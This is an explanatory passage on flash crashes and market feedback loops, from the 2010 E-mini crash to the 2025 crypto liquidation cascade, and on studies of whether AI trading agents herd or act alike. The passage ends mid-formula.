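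In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records of every trade by more than 15,000 accounts to see what the fast traders did. Using data from the three days before the crash, they picked out accounts that bought and sold all day while keeping their positions small. They classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, on 6 May or the days before, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. In the 13 minutes to 2:45, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, far more than the two groups could hold between them.

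Traders who bought futures and sold the matching shares took most of the difference. This carried the selling pressure into the share market, where a fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by more than 6%.

Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether the fast traders had changed their behaviour. For each second, they estimated:

change in position = constant + φ × previous change + δ × previous position + β₀ × price change now + β₁ × price change one second ago + … + β₂₀ × price change 20 seconds ago

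On the three normal days, β₀ was negative for market makers, so they bought while the price was falling. It was positive for high-frequency traders, who bought while the price was rising and sold while it was falling. The study links the high-frequency traders' pattern to races for stale quotes, since the fastest traders often took the last contracts on offer just before the price moved. During the crash, the relationship between price changes and trading changed for market makers but not for high-frequency traders.

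The fast traders' usual habits of holding small positions and selling quickly were enough to leave a very large sale without buyers, so the crash did not require them to panic. But the study covers only completed trades, so it can't show how many quotes they cancelled or reduced, or establish that they supplied liquidity as usual. Their share of trading fell from 34% to 29%, though total volume more than doubled.

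The official report called the rapid trading between high-frequency firms in the last 15 seconds a "hot potato" effect. These firms were on one side of about half of all trades, and the whole market was trading thousands of contracts a second. At that rate, the buy orders left at the end would have lasted well under a second. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry found the official account unconvincing. The hot-potato trading may have been more a symptom than a cause, since the firms' positions barely changed, but it still did harm if it made the sell algorithm speed up.

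### The collapse in individual shares

The futures price was already recovering when the worst falls began in individual shares. Many market makers' programs had paused automatically because prices had moved so far. The staff deciding whether to restart them told regulators they had worried about faulty data, position limits, losses and cancelled trades. Volume had risen almost tenfold, and some firms doubted their systems could handle it. Some also feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet, because so many securities were falling together.

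Some firms widened their spreads or offered fewer shares, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand but could follow only some of their usual stocks. Firms that normally filled small investors' orders themselves began sending those orders to the exchanges, which added to the selling there.

Market makers required to quote at all times often did so with stub quotes, such as a bid of one cent and an offer of $100,000, which nobody expected to be accepted. When the real quotes disappeared, orders to sell at any price reached the stub quotes. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. In its response to the report, CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, called for an end to stub quotes.

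The damage was much less widespread than those prices suggest. More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

### Rival explanations

The large sale alone does not explain the crash, since the company's earlier sale of a similar size did not cause one. Kirilenko and colleagues list several other explanations. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the link between the E-mini and the fund that tracks the same index may have broken down. If arbitrageurs could no longer reliably buy one and sell the other, the futures market had to absorb more of the selling. This would explain why the futures price fell so far, but not why the selling began.

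Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argue that warning signs appeared hours earlier. They divide trading into blocks of equal volume and calculate:

imbalance = |purchases − sales| ÷ total volume

VPIN measures the average imbalance between purchases and sales across recent blocks of equal trading volume. For example, a block of 1,000 contracts with 300 purchases and 700 sales has an imbalance of 0.4. A high average suggests severe adverse selection, so market makers may soon withdraw. Easley and colleagues found unusually high values before the flash crash of May 6, 2010. Andersen and Bondarenko later found that VPIN reached its record high only after the crash, which makes it less useful as a warning.

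The data company Nanex disputed that the sell algorithm had pushed the price down, because in its analysis the algorithm only posted offers and waited for buyers. But Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of the algorithm's orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available. Madhavan found that the exchange-traded funds that traded at stub quotes tended to be those whose trading was spread over many venues, which helps explain why some funds fell so far in price while others with similar holdings did not.

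In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao with spoofing, which in his case meant placing large E-mini sell orders that he intended to cancel. They argued that these orders had contributed to the imbalance on 6 May 2010. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing. But he had done the same on many other days without a crash, so his orders probably added to the pressure but were not enough to cause the crash.

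These explanations are mostly compatible. Traders were nervous and the market had lost more than half of its buy orders before the sale began, the algorithm sold without regard to price, and the fast traders could hold little of what it sold.

### When fast traders keep supplying liquidity

In most sudden price moves, high-frequency firms don't withdraw. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, studied the most extreme 0.1% of ten-second price moves in Nasdaq shares in 2008 and 2009. On average, high-frequency firms traded against these moves and absorbed other traders' orders. There was little evidence that the firms had caused the moves.

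This held only when one share moved by itself. When several shares had extreme moves at the same time, the firms took more liquidity than they supplied. Risk limits may explain why. Suppose a firm holds $1 million of each of ten falling shares, and each position typically gains or loses $10,000 over the next minute. If the shares move independently, the whole portfolio typically gains or loses √10 × $10,000, or about $32,000. If they all move together, it typically gains or loses $100,000, so the firm reaches its risk limit with about a third as many shares.

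Liquidity from high-frequency firms is therefore fairly dependable when one investor sells one company's shares in a hurry, but much less so when the whole market falls. The evidence comes from one exchange, so it doesn't show whether the firms were offsetting their positions elsewhere.

### Currencies and government bonds

From 2011, the Swiss National Bank kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs. On 15 January 2015 it stopped without warning, and the franc rose sharply. *Judgement Day* (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses records from the EBS trading platform to compare how people and computers traded. Algorithms withdrew liquidity and added volatility that carried no information about the franc's value, while people did the opposite.

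In a summary for the Bank of England's blog, Breedon and colleagues report that during the SNB crisis algorithms supplied less liquidity than usual, at worse prices, and that their contribution to efficient pricing fell almost to zero. They suggest that the algorithms responded in similar ways, which left the market less diverse than usual. Finance Magnates' *The Bank of England's study of the SNB crisis* adds that arbitrage opportunities reappeared because the algorithms that normally remove them were missing. The researchers found no evidence that algorithms spread the disruption to other currency pairs.

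In the published version, *Judgment day* (2023), Breedon and colleagues also attribute the difference to the central bank's signals about its intentions, which people could interpret more easily than programs could. The bank stepped aside at first and later helped to calm the market, more through these signals than through its own trades. This is the researchers' interpretation of a single event, but it suggests that the programs were limited by their ability to interpret signals as well as by their capacity.

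Human traders can also withdraw during a flash crash. On 7 October 2016, sterling fell about 9% against the dollar early in the Asian trading day and quickly recovered most of the loss. The BIS report *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) found no single cause. The market was vulnerable because few people trade sterling at that hour. Banks that had sold currency options also had to sell sterling to hedge them, and automatic orders to limit losses added to the selling. In *Market Functioning*, a speech on the episode, Salmon (2017) said that both human and automated traders withdrew liquidity.

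Central Banking's *BoE paper scrutinises 2016 sterling flash crash* describes a later study by Bank of England staff that compared price moves with trading volume. There were a great many trades, mostly small, and the later price falls were larger than the volume could explain, as one would expect if sellers were finding fewer and fewer buyers.

US government bonds had a similar episode on 15 October 2014, except that prices rose sharply before falling back. The yield on ten-year bonds fell by 16 basis points and rebounded within 12 minutes, without any obvious news. According to the official staff report, high-speed trading firms kept their spreads narrow but quoted smaller amounts, while banks widened their spreads and at times stopped quoting. The trading firms' spreads alone therefore did not show their part in the loss of liquidity.

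### A lost price feed in 2025

On 28 November 2025, a failure at a Chicago data centre shut down CME Group's currency venues for about 11 hours. *CME outage exposed FX market's futures dependency, says SNB* describes a Swiss National Bank study of the rest of the currency market during the outage. Euro-dollar spreads widened eightfold overall and almost thirtyfold for non-bank trading firms.

This event is useful because it was triggered by an outage in currency futures trading rather than by a large sale or a fall in prices. Many firms use these futures both to work out the current price and to offset their positions, and during the outage they could do neither. The firms that depended most on the futures widened their quotes most. The outage happened the day after Thanksgiving, when US trading is thin, so it may not account for all of the widening.

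The sudden fall in crypto prices in October 2025 was far more violent, but forced liquidations drove much of it.

### Which triggers AI agents would share

A general-purpose AI agent that makes markets would still have inventory and loss limits, because its owner's capital is limited. Better reasoning would not have allowed 16 accounts that normally held 4,000 contracts to take on 30,000. An agent that reported to a risk manager might also have to stop trading at the same price move as a conventional program.

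Agents could add new shared triggers. If many of them run on one company's models, an outage there would stop them all at once, much as the CME outage removed a common source of prices. The danger would be greatest in a crash, when every agent needs a response from its model at the same time and the surge in requests could slow the service even without an outage.

An agent's reasoning could help most with the data checks. In the 2010 flash crash, staff needed time to find out whether prices were real and whether a disaster had occurred. An agent could compare several data feeds and search for news about each company within seconds. That would be too slow for the final 15 seconds of the fall in futures, but fast enough for the quarter of an hour in which individual shares collapsed. Some of the staff's worries would remain, since an agent can't determine in advance which trades an exchange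 will cancel, and a lack of news doesn't prove that nothing has happened.

Agents could also help on the buying side. The official report suggested that prices moved too fast for long-term buyers to respond. A pension fund's agent could detect that a sound company was trading at a fraction of its normal price and buy at once, if the fund had approved such purchases in advance. An agent supervising a large sale could detect that volume was rising while buy orders were disappearing, and pause the sale.

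The Swiss franc episode offers some support for this, since people who could interpret the central bank did better than programs that could not. But an agent that had learned from the Flash Crash that sudden moves reverse would have bought euros too early and lost money. The euro stayed far below 1.20 francs, whereas sterling regained most of its losses within minutes.

None of this has been tested in a real crash. Replaying a past crash would prove little, because a language model's training data probably includes how it ended. A better test would use price falls in invented companies and currencies, some that reverse and some that have a lasting cause, and measure how much the agents keep buying in each.

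## Automatic selling rules that deepen a fall

A flash crash gets worse when buyers disappear. Falling prices can also create new sellers, because many investors follow rules that make them sell when prices drop or become more volatile. Their sales lower the price further, which triggers more sales.

### The feedback multiplier

Let k be the further percentage fall that results from the sales a 1% fall triggers. A shock of s percent leads to a second fall of k × s, a third of k² × s, and so on:

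total fall = s + ks + k²s + k³s + …

Multiplying both sides by k gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting one from the other leaves total × (1 − k) = s, so:

total fall = s ÷ (1 − k)

If each 1% fall triggers automatic sales that lower the price by another k%, the total fall is the initial shock multiplied by 1/(1 − k). With k = 0.4, a 5% shock becomes 5 + 2 + 0.8 + 0.32 + …, or 8.3%. If half the order book disappears, the same sales move the price twice as far, so k rises to 0.8 and the 5% shock becomes a 25% fall. If k reaches 1, each round of selling lowers the price at least as much as the one before, and the fall continues until the sellers have nothing left to sell, other investors step in to buy, or trading stops.

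Two separate things determine k:

k = dollars of sales per 1% fall × percentage fall per dollar sold

The first depends on the selling rules and how much money follows them, and the second depends on liquidity. When market makers withdraw, k rises even if the selling rules stay the same.

The formula assumes that k stays constant, which it rarely does. During a fall, k rises if market makers leave and drops if low prices attract buyers or the sellers run out. Large sales also tend to move the price less per dollar than small ones. Under the square-root rule that many researchers use, a sale four times as large moves the price only twice as far, so k shrinks as selling accumulates. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why thin markets are dangerous than for predicting the size of a crash.

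### Portfolio insurance and volatility funds

The loop is much older than modern AI. In the 1980s, many US pension funds used portfolio insurance, a formula for cutting their shareholdings as prices fell so that the fund would stay above a minimum value. A simple version is:

shares held = m × (fund value − floor)

Suppose m is 3, the fund is worth $100 million and the floor is $80 million, so the fund holds $60 million in shares. If shares fall 5%, the fund drops to $97 million and its shares to $57 million. The formula now allows only $51 million in shares, so the fund sells $6 million. From the starting position, a 1% fall triggers sales worth 2% of the fund's shareholdings.

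*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) reports that such formulas governed $60–90 billion of shares in October 1987 and that a handful of institutions did much of the selling. If the rule above had governed all of those shares, each 1% fall would have triggered $1.2–1.8 billion of sales. On 19 October the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%.

Share prices also fell steeply in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance, so the formulas can't be the whole explanation. Gennotte and Leland argued in 1990 that the automatic sales did more damage than their size suggests because other investors could not tell them from sales by people with bad news. Investors who suspected bad news were less willing to buy, so each sale pushed prices down further.

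In February 2018, the loop ran mainly through futures on the VIX, an index of how volatile investors expect US shares to be. Some exchange-traded products were designed to deliver the opposite of each day's return on these futures. A product of this kind worth $100 million would have sold $100 million of futures. If the futures rise 10%, the product is worth $90 million but the futures it has sold are worth $110 million, so it must buy $20 million of futures to match the two again. A $100 million product designed to deliver twice the daily return must also buy $20 million, because its holdings have grown to $220 million and it now needs $240 million. Both kinds therefore buy after a rise, usually near the end of the day.

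On 5 February the VIX more than doubled, and one large inverse product lost more than 90% of its value. The S&P 500 fell about 4%. The loop was much stronger in volatility futures, where these products were large compared with the market, than in shares.

Volatility-target funds spread the selling to shares. They aim for a constant level of risk, so they halve their shareholdings when measured volatility doubles. Kohli cites an estimate that up to $2 trillion of assets are under some form of volatility management, though not all of them would be sold at the same moment.

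### The crypto crash of 10 October 2025

Most trading in crypto derivatives is in perpetual futures, which have no expiry date. Some exchanges let customers hold positions worth up to 125 times their collateral, compared with about 10 to 15 times for share-index futures in Chicago. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) explains how exchanges close positions that are running out of collateral:

1. A trader deposits $1,000 and buys $10,000 of futures. A 10% fall would use up the whole deposit.
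2. After a 9% fall, the exchange's liquidation engine, an automatic program, starts to sell the position. This is a forced liquidation.
3. If the engine can't find buyers until the price is down 12%, the loss is $1,200, which is $200 more than the deposit. The exchange's insurance fund covers the difference.
4. If such losses use up the fund, the exchange closes profitable positions on the other side of the market, so that it owes the winners less. This is auto-deleveraging.

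Most exchanges start auto-deleveraging with the traders whose profit multiplied by leverage is highest. This can hurt even cautious traders. For example, someone who owns ether and has sold futures to protect against a fall in its price may lose that protection halfway through a crash.

A US announcement of new tariffs on Chinese imports triggered the fall on 10 October. The S&P 500 fell 2.7% that day. Bitcoin fell from about $122,600 in the morning to below $105,000. Most of that drop came within a few minutes late that Friday, when trading was thin. No market-wide circuit breaker paused trading.

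Falling collateral prices worsened the crash on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, because Binance valued collateral at its own market prices. Customers could use USDe as collateral, a token designed to stay at one dollar. Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* reports that USDe fell to about $0.65 on Binance while it stayed close to a dollar on most other exchanges and holders could still redeem it. Two other tokens, which represent claims on ether and on the cryptocurrency SOL, fell 80% to 90% below the value of those assets. A customer who held 10,000 USDe and needed $8,000 of collateral would have had only $6,500 by Binance's valuation and faced liquidation, even though the tokens were worth nearly $10,000 elsewhere.

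The usual figure is $19 billion of positions liquidated within 24 hours, which *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) also gives. CoinGecko puts $6.93 billion of this in the 40 minutes from 20:50 UTC, including $3.21 billion in a single minute. Coin Metrics' *The Great De-Leveraging* counted just over $5 billion for the day. The counts may cover different exchanges and hours. They are hard to check because Binance no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, as *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes.

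These totals measure the full size of the closed positions, not what traders lost. At ten times leverage, $19 billion of positions would have had about $1.9 billion of collateral behind them.

The cause is also in dispute. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a law firm's newsletter, lists a deliberate attack, excessive leverage and unregulated market makers among the theories. Star Xu, who runs the rival exchange OKX, blamed a Binance promotion that paid 12% a year on USDe. Xu said it encouraged customers to borrow against their USDe, buy more and borrow again, so a fall in USDe's price forced them to sell. Binance denied this. The promotion may have made the fall in USDe worse, but it doesn't explain why prices fell on exchanges that weren't involved in it.

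Binance paid affected customers $283 million and said it would consider redemption values when pricing such collateral. Hyperliquid, an exchange that records its trades on a public blockchain, used auto-deleveraging to close $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that this took $45–52 million more profit from winning traders than was needed to cover the losses. The value of open positions on Hyperliquid later fell by nearly half, while Binance recovered. Some traders blamed the fall on Hyperliquid's treatment of winning traders. Chitra also proves that no auto-deleveraging rule can always keep an exchange solvent, protect its revenue and treat traders fairly at the same time.

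### How strong the loop was

Hyperliquid's records allow a direct estimate of k. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) found that in the first half hour each 1% fall triggered about $59 million of forced sales in the order book. Sales of that size lowered the price by about 0.2%. That makes k about 0.2, up from 0.03 the day before, and the multiplier about 1.24.

A second estimate divides total forced sales in the order book after the crash began, $733 million, by the $644 million in the first half hour, which gives a multiplier of 1.14. This estimate is less convincing because it treats all forced sales in that half hour as the original shock, and computers can go through many rounds of liquidation in 30 minutes.

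Hyperliquid's backstop also weakened the loop by taking over 63% of the forced sales directly, without sending them to the order book. The backstop and the winning traders took on these losing positions, which reduced the selling pressure. In the worst minute, the engine had $641 million to sell and the backstop took $576 million of it. If all the forced sales had reached the order book with the same price impact per dollar, k would have been roughly 0.5 and the multiplier about 2.

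Both estimates cover only one exchange. A sale on Hyperliquid could lower prices on Binance and trigger liquidations there, which could lower prices on Hyperliquid further. The multiplier for the whole crypto market could therefore have been much higher.

Garcia Seuma also tested whether the multiplier formula predicts how large a fall will be. Across 157 episodes in the bitcoin market, falls were no larger when the estimated k had been higher beforehand. One reason is that the two parts of k tended to offset each other, since a 1% fall triggered fewer forced sales when price impact was high. The estimates also leave out the exact prices at which positions would be liquidated. If many of those prices are close together, k can jump as the market reaches them.

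Liquidity has since recovered unevenly. CFi.CN's *10/10闪崩一年后 比特币和以太币流动性已重建* (2026) reports that bitcoin order books held about $11.7 million within 1% of the price in October 2026, about 75% more than on the day of the crash. In a group of smaller coins, depth in dollars had fallen since January 2025, so a forced sale of the same size would probably move their prices more.

### AI agents that manage savings

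In October 2026, Kohli published a simulation of an "agentic wealth layer", in which AI agents manage portfolios for millions of clients. Each day, an agent checks the risk of its client's portfolio and trades. If the client has contacted it, the agent first forms views on the shares of 20 large US companies. Clients contact their agents more often after large market moves. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises, and 30% halve them after a 15% loss.

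The model's version of the feedback multiplier is 1/(1 − κ), where:

κ = π × ε × λ × α ÷ D

Here α is the share of the market that the agents manage, π is the fraction of that money under an automatic selling rule, and ε is how much the rule sells for a given price fall. The price impact of those sales is λ ÷ D, where D is market depth. If κ is 0.1 when agents manage 5% of the market and nothing else changes, it reaches 1 when they manage 50%.

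The formula assumes that price impact is proportional to the size of the sale. The main simulations instead use the square-root rule, which limits the feedback loop. Even when impact was proportional, every agent used automatic rules, and agents managed 20% of the market, κ was only about 0.06. Most of the damage in the model therefore comes from agents selling at the same time, and repeated rounds of selling add little.

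Kohli measures that damage by how far the agents push down the share index over five days in the worst 1% of cases. The fall was 0.62% when the agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. These falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with conventional automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed portfolios monthly, on different days for different clients.

The table shows how several changes affected this worst-case fall in Kohli's simulations when agents managed 5% of the market.

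| Change | Effect on the worst-case fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI providers instead of one dominant provider | 0% (±5) |
| Much more personalised views | +6% (±3) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% (±6) |
| A cap on the agents' total trading when it becomes too large | −35% (±4) |
| Slower trades, different settings and the cap together | −63% (±4) |

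More diverse views didn't help because an agent that likes one company usually sells some of its other shares to buy it, which can distort individual prices but hardly moves the index. A risk rule does move the index because it sells everything at once. The three changes to trading and risk rules had no measurable cost to clients.

The best remedy depends on the rule. Varying the settings across agents reduced the damage from volatility rules by 65%, because the agents no longer all reacted to the same rise in volatility. This did little for rules that sell after a loss. Spreading those sales over five days worked better, reducing the damage by 34%.

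A diversity of providers limits the damage when one fails. In the simulation, a false pessimistic signal lowered the index by 1.05% when sent through a provider serving 80% of the agents, but by 0.19% when the provider served 10%. When the signal reached every provider, the index fell by about 1.2% however many providers there were. The finding about views therefore depends on agents mostly disagreeing about which shares to own. If they all turned against shares in general, their views could also cause a market-wide fall.

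Diversity appears to matter more in international investment. Toledo, Dimotta Bré and Montes-Rojas (2026), in *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy*, studied flows into shares in 19 emerging markets from 2000 to 2024. Outflows after US monetary shocks tended to be larger when algorithmic funds behaved more alike, but only in volatile periods, and the association weakened when the 2008–09 crisis was excluded. This is compatible with Kohli's finding, because these funds were deciding how much to invest in a whole country, while Kohli's agents were mostly choosing between shares. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that adding agents can't remove the risk from a model they all share.

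Kohli's simulation uses real share returns from 1990 to 2022, and the providers' market shares and the similarity of their models are also based on measurements. Kohli assumes the proportion of agents using each risk rule and the agents' share of the market. The agents follow fixed equations and are not language models. The simulation also has no investors who anticipate the agents' sales. Such investors could either buy the shares cheaply or sell ahead of the agents and deepen the fall.

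When Kohli added agents managing 10% of the market to past crises, they made the 2020 fall 8.6 percentage points deeper but the 2008 fall 1.5 points shallower. In 2008, the slower crisis, the agents sold early and bought back in before the bottom. Their effect on the falls of 2018 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### A multiplier that grows with adoption

An April 2026 version of *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) set out a theory in which AI adoption itself raises the multiplier:

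M = 1 ÷ (1 − r), where r = φ × ρ × β ÷ λ′

Here φ is the share of institutions using AI, ρ is how similar their signals are, β is how strongly AI forecasts influence the prices they predict, and λ′ is a scaled measure of price impact. If the AI systems predict a fall, their users sell and the price drops. The forecast then appears correct, which encourages more selling.

If ρ is 0.60, β is 0.28 and λ′ is 0.4, doubling adoption from 35% to 70% raises the multiplier from 1.17 to 1.42 and more than doubles the extra fall. In the full theory, the increase is steeper because signals become more similar and forecasts more influential as adoption grows. Investors who rely on AI also lose the skill to judge shares for themselves, which makes the process hard to reverse.

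Meng and Chen set adoption at 70% and estimated a multiplier between 1.18 and 1.54. They based ρ on how similar returns were among funds they classed as AI users, but those returns may be similar because the funds hold similar shares. They based β on how long prices stay away from estimates of companies' value, but slow learning by ordinary investors would produce the same pattern. The inputs therefore come from market data but are not direct measures of the feedback from AI.

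In November, Meng and Chen replaced the theory with a study of US fund filings that gives it little support. Returns were no more alike among 601 funds whose advisers disclosed using AI than among 1,422 funds whose advisers did not. The first group's sales overlapped slightly more during market stress in March 2020, August 2024 and April 2025, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Disclosure is also a poor measure of use. The study used an AI classifier to identify which advisers had disclosed using AI, and a second classifier applying the same rule to the same documents agreed with it only weakly. The filings do not show which funds share a model.

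## Whether AI traders make the same decisions at the same time

Economists use "herding" to mean following other traders' actions instead of one's own information. In public debate, the word often covers any crowd that trades in the same direction, even if nobody is copying anyone else. Traders can also act alike because they react to the same information or reason in the same way. Shared reasoning could matter more once many AI agents run on a few language models.

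A thousand agents might sell a share within the same minute for different reasons, each with a different remedy. If they sold because they saw others selling, an exchange could reduce the problem by publishing less information about recent trades. If they all read the same false report, they need more varied sources. If they read different reports but share a model that gives too much weight to bad news, their owners need to use different models. Trading records alone rarely show which reason applies, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. Collusion, in which traders cooperate to raise their joint profit, is a separate problem.

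### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Funds that trade by formula suffered from acting alike long before anyone traded with language models. Kohli notes that in August 2007, quantitative share funds with similar positions cut them at the same time. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo published the best-known account of this in 2011.

Many of these funds were market-neutral. They bought shares their formulas rated as cheap and sold short (borrowed and sold) a similar amount of shares rated as expensive, so a general rise or fall in the market cost them little. The funds had built their formulas separately, but from the same price records, company accounts and published research, so they held many of the same positions.

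Suppose a fund has $100 million of capital, has bought $400 million of shares and has sold $400 million of other shares short. Another fund with similar positions needs cash, so it sells the shares it had bought and buys back those it had sold short. If this lowers the price of the bought shares by 1% and raises the price of the shorted shares by 1%, the first fund loses $4 million on each side, a total of 8% of its capital, although the average share price has not changed. To keep each side at four times its remaining capital, it must cut each to $368 million. It therefore sells $28 million of the bought shares and buys back $36 million of the shorted shares, which lowers the price of the former and raises the price of the latter further.

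Khandani and Lo concluded that the losses probably began when at least one large fund closed its positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere. Without access to the funds' records, they inferred this from the simulated returns of a common strategy. The strategy lost heavily for three days and regained much of the loss on the fourth, which suggests that forced trading, rather than news about the companies, had moved prices. The S&P 500 finished the week slightly higher, so the episode barely showed in the market as a whole.

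The funds' similar positions became dangerous when one fund had to trade quickly. Similar programs did no visible harm in the currency market from 2003 to 2007, where many of them were correcting the same price gaps.

### An experiment on copying

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested whether language models copy other traders. They reran an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, replacing the original 32 professionals from London financial institutions with AI agents.

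The asset has a starting price of 50 and will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader may get a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A white signal suggests 100 and a blue one suggests 0. Each trade then works as follows:

1. The traders see the current price and all earlier trades.
2. Each trader states whether they would buy, sell or do nothing after a white signal, and what they would do after a blue one.
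3. A computer picks one trader, draws a signal and carries out that trader's decision.
4. A computerised market maker adjusts the price to reflect the trade.

Asking traders what they would do under each signal shows which ones ignore their own information, because those traders choose the same trade for both. Economists call this behavior a cascade. It is herding if the trade follows the majority of earlier trades, and contrarian if it goes against them.

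In one version, the market maker knows that every trader has a signal, so copying other traders is never profitable. After one purchase, the market maker raises the price to 70 to reflect what the first trader knew. A trader with a white signal should now value the asset at about 84, and one with a blue signal at 50, so it still makes sense to buy on white and sell on blue.

In the other version, copying can pay. The market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance that anyone has information, so it moves the price slowly. A trader with a signal knows that information exists and that 95% of the other traders have it too. Let b be the number of purchases minus the number of sales so far. The odds that the asset is worth 100 are then:

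market maker's odds = 1.17ᵇ

informed trader's odds = 2.26ᵇ × 7/3 after a white signal, or 2.26ᵇ × 3/7 after a blue one

When b is 3, the market maker's odds are about 1.6 to 1, which gives a price of 62. A trader with a blue signal should put the odds at about 4.9 to 1, which makes the asset worth 83, and should therefore buy despite the bad signal. This situation arose in one session, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only its own signal. It valued the asset at 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, so it chose to sell on blue.

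Hansen and Lee tested four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. All are now old, and the newest dates from February 2025. The table gives the average results as percentages of all decisions.

| Decision | Professionals, copying never pays | AI agents, copying never pays | Professionals, copying can pay | AI agents, copying can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows own signal, white or blue | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 |
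| Follows one signal, does nothing on the other | 19.6 | 29.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| Makes the same trade on both signals (cascade) | 19.0 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Does nothing on either signal | 12.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Trades against own signal both times | 3.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The AI agents never herded. All of their cascades went against the crowd, for the same reason that Claude 3.7 did not copy others when it had the chance. An agent that values the asset at 70 or 30, depending on its signal, will sell at a price of 75 either way, even though the price is high because others had good news. Hansen and Lee estimate that the professionals followed the crowd in 5% to 6% of decisions, so the agents could improve on them only slightly.

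A bank would probably tune its agents for profit. Hansen and Lee imitated this by stating in the prompt when, according to theory, following the crowd would be profitable. In the version of the experiment where herding can be profitable, these agents herded in 47% of decisions, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experiment's currency. They still missed many opportunities, since herding would have been profitable in 82% of decisions. Telling an agent only that it was a professional trained to maximise profit made little difference. The untuned agents avoided herding because they overlooked the information in other people's trades, and a model that reasons better may not overlook it.

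Herding can be profitable for traders and still harm the market. Hansen and Lee used the behaviour they had measured to simulate markets of 100 trades. The typical market reached the asset's true value fastest with the tuned agents, but the average error across those agents' markets never fell to zero. By the last trade, three-quarters of these markets were within 0.13 of the true value, but the worst was off by 99.99 because its agents had herded on a false early signal.

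### Much more copying in a test with songs

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports far more copying in a different task. The researchers adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. For each of 13 models, they created 12,960 agents with different personal profiles. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. One group did not see others' choices. Sixteen other groups saw how many times each song had been recommended so far, and eight of those also saw the most popular songs listed first.

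The researchers measured how far the visible totals pulled each group away from the independent choices:

divergence = sum over all songs of p × log(p ÷ q)

The divergence compares a song's share of recommendations when agents could see the totals (p) with its share when they could not (q). If two songs each get half the recommendations when the totals are hidden but split them 80–20 when the totals are visible, the divergence is 0.19. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure when the songs were in random order, and about four times when popular songs came first. For every model, when popular songs came first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did.

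The comparison with humans is rough, because people heard the music and downloaded it, while the agents only read lyrics. More capable models copied less, and GPT-5 was close to the human figure when popular songs came first.

The two experiments differ in ways that probably explain much of the gap. Each purchase of a share raises the price for the next buyer, which discourages copying, whereas a song does not become more expensive as it becomes popular. Hansen and Lee's agents could also rely on an easy calculation because their signal had a stated accuracy, while someone judging song lyrics has nothing so definite. Real investors also face changing prices, as in the first experiment, but much of their information is as vague as in the second. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which models given a company report largely copied whatever analyst rating it contained, even a fake one.

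### Acting alike without copying

Agents that rarely herd can still act alike. In the version of the Federal Reserve experiment where copying other traders can be profitable, three of the four models followed their own signal every time, so any two copies of one of those models would have made the same trade given the same signal. Hansen and Lee suggest that agents' reliance on private information could make their reactions more varied, but only if that information differs between agents.

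In another test, they switched the colours so that red was the good signal and green the bad one, and explained this in the instructions. Claude 3.5 then got every decision the wrong way round, selling on good news and buying on bad. Claude 3.7 behaved much as before. If a bank had used a thousand copies of Claude 3.5 as traders, they would all have made the same error without imitating one another.

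Language models may also make the same choices as one another even when the rewards favor different ones. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which people learned to choose differently from one another once the payoffs rewarded it, while language models kept choosing alike. In trading, this would reduce profits, since a strategy usually earns less as more traders adopt it.

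### Why more models remove only part of a shared error

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similarly different models trade. They split each agent's trade into two parts:

trade = λ × (true value − price) + r

The first part moves the price towards the asset's value, and λ measures how strongly the agent responds to the gap between the two. The residual r is everything that does not depend on this gap, such as a reaction to a recent price trend or to the tone of an analyst's comment. Such reactions can still be sensible.

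If the agents' residuals are unrelated, some buy a little too much, others buy too little, and the errors mostly cancel. If the residuals are correlated, part of the error remains however many agents there are. Suppose there are N agents, each residual has variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' residuals is ρ. The variance of a sum includes each agent's own variance and the covariance of every ordered pair of agents. There are N variances of σ² and N × (N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides its variance by N²:

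variance of average = [N × σ² + N × (N − 1) × ρσ²] ÷ N²

which simplifies to:

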